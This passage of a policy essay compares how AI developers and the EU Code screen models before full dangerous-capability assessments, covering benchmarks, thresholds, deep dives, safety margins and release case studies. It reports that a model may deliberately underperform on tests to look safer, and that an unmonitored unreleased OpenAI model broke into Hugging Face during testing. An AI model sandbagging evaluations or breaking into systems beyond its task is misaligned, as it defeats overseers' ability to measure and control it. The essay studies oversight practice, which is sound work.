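| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | 73.1% | No |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 48.8% | Yes |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 42.6% | Yes |

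ProtocolQA fails the rule even though a human expert scored 79% on it, higher than any model in METR's list. This matters little for Microsoft's current tests of general ability, but if the company applied the same rule to tests of dangerous skills, it might have to drop a test just as models approached expert level.

The rule also forces Microsoft to replace its benchmarks as models improve. A score on a new benchmark means little without other models' scores to compare it with, and the framework doesn't require Microsoft to run the new benchmark on its earlier models.

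### When Microsoft repeats its tests

Microsoft runs the screen during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. It added the check after post-training, the stage in which developers fine-tune a model for use, in 2026. The pre-deployment check should already catch any gains from post-training, but the added check gives an earlier warning, which is useful if staff begin working with a model inside the company months before customers get it. Microsoft's framework sets no interval for tests during pretraining, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all specified one in their first frameworks.

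Microsoft also repeats the screen at least every six months to catch later improvements to existing models. In 2025 it promised to repeat the full assessment on the same schedule, but the 2026 version requires another full assessment only after a material change to the deployed model's risk profile. Microsoft describes the new schedule in its change log as matching emerging industry standards.

Suppose Microsoft fully assesses a model in January, and by July outside programmers have written software that makes it much better at long tasks. The 2025 text required another full assessment in July regardless. Now Microsoft has to repeat the screen, and the model gets a full assessment only if the screen shows frontier capabilities or the company decides that the risk profile has changed. The text gives two examples, opening a model to fine-tuning and fine-tuning it significantly. Both are changes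 to the model or to users' access, and the framework is less clear about improvements that other people discover.

### "Frontier capabilities" has no number

After the screen, a model goes to full assessment if it demonstrates "frontier capabilities". A footnote in the 2025 version defined these as either "a significant jump in performance" beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance above the frontier in a majority of them (at least four). Microsoft never specified how large a significant jump was.

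For example, suppose the best existing models score 60 in all six abilities. A model that scores 75 in science and 55 in the other five might qualify by the definition's first route, depending on whether 15 points is significant. A model that scores 61 in four abilities and 55 in the other two qualifies by the second route, even though it leads by only one point. A model that scores 60 in all six does not qualify, because it only matches the best existing models.

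The last case is the most worrying. If the best models on the market can already help someone build a weapon, a model that equals them probably can too, yet it would skip the full assessment. The standard also rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. A partial defence is that another model of the same quality adds little danger if criminals can already use the existing ones. Microsoft accepts a version of this reasoning within its full assessment, where it considers how much a model adds to the tools already available. It is a much weaker reason for skipping the assessment, because a competitor's model may have strong safeguards and Microsoft's might be easier to misuse.

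The 2026 version does not define "frontier capabilities." The definition was in a footnote to the sentence about which models to screen, and the footnote was lost when Microsoft rewrote that sentence to refer to the law. The term still appears in the next paragraph as the criterion for which models get a full assessment. The change log doesn't list the deletion separately, which suggests it was an oversight.

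The deletion could make the rule stricter or looser. In ordinary usage, a model that matches the best models has frontier capabilities, so the model that scores 60 in every ability might now get a full assessment. But Microsoft could also decide that a model that leads slightly in four abilities doesn't qualify, and outsiders who objected would no longer have a published definition to cite.

### Why Microsoft tests general abilities

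Microsoft says it uses general benchmarks because they currently provide "the most useful leading indicator" of dangerous capabilities, and that it will move the screen towards direct tests of those capabilities as evaluations mature. General benchmarks are cheap to run, other companies publish scores on them, and testers don't have to handle dangerous information. But the approach depends on dangerous ability rising together with general ability, and Microsoft leaves open the empirical question of whether it does.

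The stated plan is almost the same in both versions, apart from the two new dangers, and neither sets a date. The 2026 text does take one small step towards direct testing. For each danger, Microsoft now identifies technical bottlenecks, the difficult steps on the way to causing harm, and uses them in the screen to rule out some scenarios early. For example, it could set aside a cyberattack scenario that depended on a step the model clearly couldn't perform. A developer can go further with inexpensive tests, as in METR's template, which includes benchmarks for biology and cybersecurity in the screen from the start.

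### NVIDIA's three criteria

NVIDIA assigns a risk category while a product is still in the design phase. The company's "preliminary risk assessment", as Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe it, considers the model's intended use, its capabilities and its level of autonomy. Each criterion gets a score from 1 to 5, and the highest of the three becomes the model's risk score:

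score = max(intended use, capabilities, autonomy).

Taking the maximum prevents low scores from offsetting a high one, as they can in an average. The examples in the table come from NVIDIA, which says its list is not exhaustive.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | Users send requests to the model over the internet | Engineers document evaluation results |
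| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers document evaluation results |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities" | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
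| 5 | No example | "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

The most important threshold is a score of 4, at which a completed detailed assessment becomes mandatory. A model that detects objects in a shop scores 1 if people supervise it. The same kind of model scores 3 if surgeons use it to find instruments, because healthcare scores 3. It scores 5 if it runs as an autonomous agent without user approval. If NVIDIA moved a transport product into defence, the product's score would rise from 3 to 4, and a business unit leader would have to approve it before release.

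This method is sensible for sorting ordinary products but less suitable for finding models that could help cause mass harm. A model that discovers molecules for a healthcare company scores 3 for its use, 3 for its capability and perhaps 1 for autonomy, so its overall score is 3 and no detailed assessment is mandatory. Yet a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Elsewhere, Simkin and colleagues suggest adapting a chemistry benchmark, MoleculeNet, to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. The screen may still recommend parts of the detailed assessment for products with lower scores.

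In the detailed assessment, engineers give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The highest values are 4 for frequency and 2 for each of the others, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The formula doesn't include the number of people harmed, so a sudden, permanent injury to one patient gets the same severity score as a sudden, permanent disaster affecting thousands. NVIDIA also stress-tests frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, so the screen has to identify which models are frontier models before those tests take place.

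### Is a category better than a compute threshold?

Simkin and colleagues concede that such simple categories have known reliability problems, but they believe their three criteria are a more effective proxy for risk than compute thresholds. They cite a Frontier Model Forum paper alongside this claim but present no data comparing the two methods.

For many of NVIDIA's products, product category is probably a better screen than training compute. A small vision model in a car can kill someone, but its training compute would never attract attention. Compute also doesn't show whether a person has to approve what a model does. Product category is less useful for language models, because "text generation" describes both a weak model from 2019 and the strongest model of 2026. Their dangerous capabilities are very different, and training compute would at least distinguish between them. NVIDIA's method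 seems better than compute for accidents that depend on where a product operates, but worse for the severe misuse that safety frameworks are mainly about.

NVIDIA doesn't lower a score because of ordinary safety measures, so the perception system of an automated vehicle remains a 3 even if it works perfectly. But the company can lower a score by restricting a model's use. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that moves from 5 to 4 after engineers evaluate it under well-defined conditions and then add technical controls that prevent its use outside them.

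This reduction keeps the detailed assessment but moves its approval from an independent committee to a business unit leader. A further reduction from 4 to 3 would remove the obligation to do the assessment. Simkin and colleagues give no example of that, but their general statement that use restrictions can lower a score doesn't rule it out. The restriction also has to work. NVIDIA releases many models for anyone to download, and people who have a copy can often remove the developer's limits. Simkin and colleagues accept that downloadable models offer fewer opportunities to reduce risk.

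### One language model, two scores

Suppose NVIDIA designs a general-purpose language model for no particular industry, which people will use by sending requests over the internet. It scores 1 for both use and autonomy, so the screening result depends entirely on how the assessor describes its capabilities.

| Description of capabilities | Use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Overall | Detailed assessment mandatory? |
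|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Text generation" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes, with committee approval |

Both descriptions fit a modern language model, which generates text and which users can ask to write software, plan experiments or do things its developers never considered. Since the highest score counts, an assessor who notes both should arrive at 5. If the assessor recorded only "text generation", the score would be too low, and the screen might not reveal the mistake because the assessor works from a design, before any test results exist. NVIDIA does review its assessments periodically and repeats them after significant changes. It also scans models before release with Garak, a tool that tries known ways of making language models misbehave. Garak looks for weaknesses in a model's defences and does not measure whether the model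 could help build a weapon.

A frontier model would also score 5 under the framework, which defines one as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. An assessor could therefore decide that this rule didn't apply to a model that only equalled them. The "undefined capabilities" category has no such condition and should still lead to a score of 5.

In its framework, which applies from August 2025, NVIDIA states that it has no frontier models under development. On 16 March 2026, it launched a coalition of AI companies to develop open, "frontier-level" models (NVIDIA, 2026), and it describes its language model Nemotron 3 Ultra as offering "frontier-level intelligence". These announcements don't necessarily contradict the framework, since a frontier-level model may match the best models without exceeding them. But they show why the score should depend on what the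 model can do, whether or not NVIDIA calls it a frontier model.

### Other developers

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, describes a clear screening stage in the text that METR quoted in December 2025. The company begins with benchmarks relevant to a particular dangerous capability. If its model does worse on the public ones than another company's model that has been shown to be definitively below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too. This saves G42 an expensive assessment, but any mistake in the other company's elicitation carries over to G42's conclusion. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 moves on to in-depth testing.

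Meta's earlier framework also had two stages. The company tested a first version of a model in each risk area and continued testing only if the model performed well enough. In April 2026, Meta announced a significantly updated framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The earlier two-stage rule is not evidence that the current framework has a screen.

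The passages METR quotes from Amazon and Naver, a South Korean internet company, describe no separate screen. Amazon evaluates new frontier models during training and before deployment, and retests deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, which resembles the fixed schedules of 2023. METR's section on the timing of evaluations doesn't quote Cohere or xAI, but this is only weak evidence that they have no screen, because the section also omits NVIDIA, which has one.

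## 2025 to 2026: frequent automated tests and occasional full assessments

Anthropic, Magic and Microsoft used preliminary screening to decide which models got a full assessment. Under a looser arrangement introduced in April 2025, OpenAI runs automated tests on every release that its framework covers, and experts study some models in more depth, partly to check that the automated tests work. Google DeepMind uses tests that give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also combines light tests with full assessments, but developers that sign it must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market.

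### OpenAI's reason for the change

OpenAI's 2023 beta called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during a training run. That schedule works best when models improve mainly through bigger training runs, but by 2025 they could also improve in other ways. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". To keep pace, it had built a growing set of automated tests. Experts would still carry out "deep dives", its name for full assessments, to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

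OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer sets a compute interval for testing, and its list of twelve key changes doesn't mention the removal. It instead requires every covered model to go through the automated tests before deployment. A model still in development doesn't have to be tested unless OpenAI's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release, in which case the company chooses when during development to test it.

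### Which systems OpenAI tests

The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it would open up a new route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

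OpenAI covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. (A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a model that has crossed a threshold.) It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any system that can act on its own and substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
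- an existing model that becomes available in a significantly different way, such as through the release of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- a minor update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. (A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from a larger model's answers.)

The last example is circular because OpenAI has to test an update if its capabilities have grown unexpectedly, but it usually finds this out by testing. Suppose engineers expect an update to improve a model's writing, and it also makes the model much better at finding flaws in software. If no ordinary product benchmark reveals this and no employee notices it, the update could reach the public without the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal leaders, decides ambiguous cases, but only after someone notices that they are ambiguous.

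Under a footnote, variants that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model already found to be below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. This is reasonable for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable, but riskier for fine-tuning, which can make a model much better in one field. The original finding may also have rested on automated tests alone, and any mistake in it would carry over to every variant.

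### What the automated tests measure

OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", measure proxies for a dangerous capability. They are more directly related to that capability than Microsoft's benchmarks of general ability. In 2025 the biology tests covered sensitive information at five stages of creating a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. They also tested whether the model could use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

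OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. The testing should also match the access users will have, so if OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers might fine-tune the model as an attacker could.

Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't include these scores or explain what happens when a model passes the indicative threshold on one test but not on another.

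An outsider would struggle to work out the right score because the capability thresholds are imprecise. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published a critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. According to the critique, it is unclear whether High capability in biology means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. A test designer who assumed the first figure would choose a much lower score than one who assumed the second.

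### What happens after the tests

OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides on the next step.

| Automated test results | Options that the framework describes |
|---|---|
| Below the indicative thresholds | Conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action, or recommend a deep dive |
| Above an indicative threshold | Conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or recommend a deep dive |

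The group asks for a deep dive if it needs more evidence, but no score triggers one automatically. It is less clear whether the group could clear a model without a deep dive if the model scored above an indicative threshold. OpenAI describes a negative finding only for models below the threshold, but it presents the options as examples and bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

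The group can also skip the deep dive and assume the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has at times done this when it had no direct evidence that a model had crossed one but couldn't rule it out. This is cautious and may be quicker than a long study, but a company that assumes a model is High still doesn't know how far the model is from Critical.

### No deep dive is compulsory

A deep dive can include attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies in biology, tests by outside organisations, and anything else the group requests. These methods are slow and expensive, and the automated tests are meant to save OpenAI from repeating them for every release.

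The framework doesn't require a deep dive for any particular model. Its introduction mentions "periodic deeper dives" but doesn't set a period. Even when automated results suggest that a model has reached Critical or is close to it, the group "retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations". No other passage supports reading "when" as referring only to timing, which would mean that a deep dive had to happen eventually. Outside testing is also optional. OpenAI will work with third parties if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible.

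The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the final decisions. The board of directors can reverse them. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The group's discretion over deep dives therefore affects a decision only if leadership is willing to wait for the results.

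### Using the expensive test to check the cheap one

When a screen is a true gate, its result is final for every model it doesn't flag. OpenAI's automated tests can work the same way for a single release, because the group may clear a model on low scores alone. But OpenAI also uses deep dives to validate the automated tests. Over many releases, the deep dives should show how far the company can trust a low score, but whether they do depends on which models get them.

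OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall:

precision = (dangerous models flagged) / (all models flagged)

recall = (dangerous models flagged) / (all dangerous models)

OpenAI can measure the precision of its automated tests through deep dives on the models they flag, but to measure recall, it also has to do deep dives on some models the tests would clear.

A few such checks reveal little if the company picks the models at random. Suppose a share p of the models below the mark is dangerous, and a deep dive always recognises a dangerous model. The chance that n deep dives all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share of missed models that n clean results leave plausible:

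p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Deep dives on cleared models, all finding nothing | Share of cleared models that could still be dangerous |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |

A company can learn most from a deep dive on a model that scored just below the mark, since such a model is more likely to be dangerous than the weakest ones. If experts find that it is far from being able to help with a weapon, the mark is probably low enough for similar models too. Experts can also check whether the test leaves out a step in making a weapon. OpenAI may therefore need far fewer than 30 deep dives, although it would have to repeat some when a new generation of models gained new kinds of ability.

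OpenAI's incentives, however, favor deep dives on models with alarming automated results. A deep dive might clear such a model and spare OpenAI from adding new safeguards, whereas a deep dive after reassuring results takes time and can only confirm them or show that the model is more dangerous. If the group asks for deep dives only when it feels unsure, most will probably go to models with high scores, and OpenAI will learn much more about precision than about recall. Requiring deep dives on a few low-scoring models each year would correct this, but the framework has no such rule.

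### The missing safety buffer

The author of the AI Lab Watch critique thought the new framework had a more sensible structure than the old one and welcomed its wide scope. The main objection to its approach to testing was that it had no safety buffer. OpenAI regards the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts and tools. But a company that wants to clear a model needs an upper bound. It can estimate one by adding a margin for better elicitation:

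clear the model only if score + margin < indicative threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 54. Without a margin, OpenAI could clear the model on that score. But if better prompts and tools have typically added 10 points in the months after a release, the model could later reach 64. A margin of 10 points would have stopped OpenAI from clearing it.

The objection is mostly right. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but it gives no figure or method. It does suggest using "a conservative upper bound" for models that deliberately underperform on tests, but this is a kind of buffer for that problem only. In May 2026 it added a general reference to "appropriate safety margins" in another framework, again without a figure.

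A safety buffer would also have helped with deadlines. According to the critique, OpenAI had previously rushed its tests to finish them before a release. The author thought a company unwilling to delay releases would do better to use a buffer than to try to fit in all its testing beforehand. With a large enough buffer, results from a slightly earlier version of the model could suffice.

The author was harsher about outside checks, writing that OpenAI had ignored its promise in the 2023 beta to have qualified independent parties audit its results. The author called the new wording, which leaves the decision to OpenAI, weaker but more honest.

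### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The case shows the danger of letting an estimate of a model's capabilities, whatever its source, determine whether the model is monitored.

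OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical on 1 September and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of continuing a training run. OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework's levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

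The April 2025 version therefore seems to be the current one. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra received that rating before such an update, and no published revision has limited the Safety Advisory Group's discretion over deep dives for Critical models.

OpenAI has since arranged more outside scrutiny, though mostly not of its automated capability tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR and three other organisations would get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training to check alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended. A similar review of the automated capability tests would address the problem of recall much more directly.

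### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its February 2025 framework, the company watches for them with "early warning evaluations", each of which has an alert threshold. A model that crosses the alert threshold may reach the dangerous level before the company next runs the tests, whereas a model that crosses OpenAI's indicative threshold may have reached the level already.

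Google DeepMind's definition therefore includes a buffer. As in Anthropic's first policy, the gap between the alert and the danger has to cover the progress models make between tests. For example, if the danger begins at a score of 70, scores rise by 3 points a month and the company tests every four months, the alert should be no higher than 58. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the company has to lower the alert to 46 or test every two months. Google DeepMind's framework allows for both responses when progress makes the buffer too small, but it gives no scores that outsiders could use to check the calculation.

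When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and involves outside experts as needed. This is closer to a true gate than OpenAI's design because a particular result leads to further assessment. It also has the usual weakness of a gate, since the company has no reason to look further if a model stays below the threshold.

### Light and full assessments in the European Code

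The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

Developers that sign the Code promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life. They set the trigger points for these tests in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and justify their choices. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. Depending on the results, developers may have to examine the model more closely or carry out a full assessment.

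The developer must do a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again if something materially undermines the conclusion that its risks were acceptable. In each assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. A good result on a light test can therefore shorten the full assessment but, unlike under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, can't replace it.

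The Code does relax some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The developer also has to know enough about that model to make the comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each type of risk, the developer then has to show that:

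- it doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks are all equal to or below the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin of error
- there is no known difference in the models' design, abilities, behaviour, uses or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

The word "all" makes this stricter than a comparison of averages, as an invented example shows.

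| Benchmark | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, first test | 62 | 58 |
| Biology, second test | 48 | 46 |
| Cybersecurity | 55 | 58 |
| Average | 55 | 54 |

The new model is slightly worse on average. Under the Code it could count as similarly safe for biological risk, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2024 screen used a weighted average and allowed an advance of almost 4x, so it would probably have let this model skip a full assessment altogether.

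The benefit under the Code is smaller, and the developer must still do the full assessment before release. If the new model qualifies on a risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the regular update of its report to the EU's AI Office. The rule also has weak points, because the developer chooses which benchmarks are relevant, and a model that deliberately underperformed would look safer than it was.

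### How OpenAI applies the Code

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, which has the same title as Microsoft's, to explain how it complies with the Code and California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower bar for harm, which a single incident can meet by killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in losses. But it doesn't lower the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity to match. The upper two of its three tiers repeat the descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word, so automated tests in these fields still have to detect much the same abilities.

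The new framework also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI is still developing its approach to this risk and believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. It has no established light or full test for manipulation.

For the other risks, OpenAI still combines automated tests before deployment with additional evidence, such as work by human experts, when it analyses whether a model has reached a threshold. This sounds firmer than the 2025 wording, which left deep dives to the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much additional evidence it needs or whether the evidence has to be new for each model, and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

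The Code calls for lighter tests at the trigger points throughout a model's life, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. OpenAI's public framework summarizes the one it maintains under the Code, so the full version may be stricter.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The framework doesn't specify whether an update becomes due if the planned release is delayed. For example, if OpenAI skipped a July update because it expected a new model in August, and the release moved to October,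 the report on the existing model would be nine months old by then.

The lighter tests matter most after release. OpenAI uses them to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. For models under the EU AI Act, it completes a new risk assessment before updating the report. The lighter tests therefore serve as a screen again, because a reassuring result can mean that OpenAI doesn't reassess a model already in use.

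## 2025 to 2026: how models below the screen were handled

The frameworks leave so much to the developer's judgement that how companies treated particular models is better evidence of how screening works than the texts alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about several releases to show what they tested and why. In 2025 both companies treated some releases as too weak, or too small an advance, to need the usual process. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was rating even its small models High.

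### Claude Opus 4.1: exempt, but tested anyway

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, which it had fully assessed before its release in May. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model met neither criterion of the company's screen, so new evaluations under the policy were "not required".

Outsiders can confirm that the six-month criterion didn't apply, because only about three months had passed since Opus 4. They have to take Anthropic's word on the 4x criterion. The company didn't publish a figure for the advance in effective compute, name the tests it relied on, or say who made the decision.

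Anthropic chose to run some tests on Opus 4.1 anyway, all automated, to track the model's progress and check its own assumptions. It wanted to confirm that the model was well below ASL-4, the next level of danger in its policy. For weapons, that level means being able to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic ran no human uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and no new pre-release tests with government partners. It also left out one of its two suites of AI research tests and part of its cybersecurity suite.

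| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | None given |
| Virology, second long task | 0.72 | 0.67 | None given |
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x | 4x |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | None |

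The scores are close, which fits Anthropic's description of an incremental update. But some of these tests could easily have missed a moderate improvement. If the ±0.09 in creative biology is a 95% margin for each model, and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √2 × 0.09, or about 0.13. The real change could then range from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.14.

The AI research scores look noisier still. Opus 4.1 scored about a third lower than its predecessor on text-based reinforcement learning, and in another test its best speedup of low-level code was 58x, compared with its predecessor's 73x. Both scores are the best result from a set of attempts, so luck affects them heavily, and the update probably didn't make the model that much worse at research.

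On the programming problems, Opus 4.1 scored 1.8 higher than Opus 4 and 2.6 below the threshold. Two more gains of that size would have crossed it, even though each would have looked small on its own. Anthropic compares every model with the last fully assessed one to catch this kind of gradual increase.

One of the optional tests measures whether a model can design DNA sequences that get past the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA. In the addendum, Anthropic corrected two of the five scores it had reported on this test in May. The correction was an unexpected benefit of running the optional tests, since a company that skipped them all would have had less reason to recheck its old results.

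Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that all of the testing was optional, so a developer that ran none of these tests would also have complied with the screening rule.

### GPT-4.1: no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same month it published its new Preparedness Framework. It did not publish a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its models. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release* noted that OpenAI had published such reports for earlier fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in at least some areas. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred the websites it built to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

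In its defence, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When CyberScoop asked about its policy, a spokesperson cited the passage in the framework on deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI had said it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier. In May, Windows Central quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, in intelligence.

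These answers rely on three different standards. A model can be weaker than o3, or than the best model in the industry, and still have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold in one field, such as cybersecurity. Only the "plausible chance" standard is about danger, and CyberScoop's account of OpenAI's reply includes no test results relevant to it. Heidecke's comparison is a decent argument for the exemption if OpenAI had tested o3 thoroughly and GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in each dangerous field as well as overall. Without a system card, outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-4.1 was weaker in each field, or tell whether OpenAI had skipped the tests or only the report.

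Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the narrower complaint that the company should be clearer about having backed off an earlier commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, and he thought it better to drop a promise than to keep it on paper and ignore it.

SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as a financial adviser with 11 security rules, simulating more than 1,000 cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow intentional misuse. These results provide little evidence about whether the exemption was right, because SplxAI measured how well the models followed a chatbot's instructions and didn't test whether they could help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

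The results that OpenAI released a month after the launch also don't measure dangerous capabilities. On 14 May it opened a public page of safety scores for GPT-4.1 and other models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people, and 0.71 on following system messages, the highest-ranking instructions, when they conflict with the user's.

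### Codex-Spark: using a test to decide on a "plausible chance"

Assuming that a minor release was harmless became harder during 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The later model's version number suggests a small update, and a six-month rule would not have required a new assessment between August and November. OpenAI wrote in December that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

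OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, was consistent with this. In an announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, OpenAI said it had run "baseline evaluations for cyber and other capabilities" and then determined that the model did not have a plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology.

OpenAI tested Codex-Spark first and used the results to decide whether it had a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. This seems better than relying on expectations, which can be wrong in the cases that matter. However, OpenAI gave only its conclusion in the passage about this decision, so readers can't tell from it whether the model was far below the threshold or close to it.

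By contrast, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, the more capable model of the same generation, as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

OpenAI's reporting on small models also improved after GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 system card from August 2025 concentrated on two main models and included evaluations of the others in an appendix. When OpenAI later released GPT-5.4 mini and nano, it published a system card addendum for them.

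### Small models that reached High

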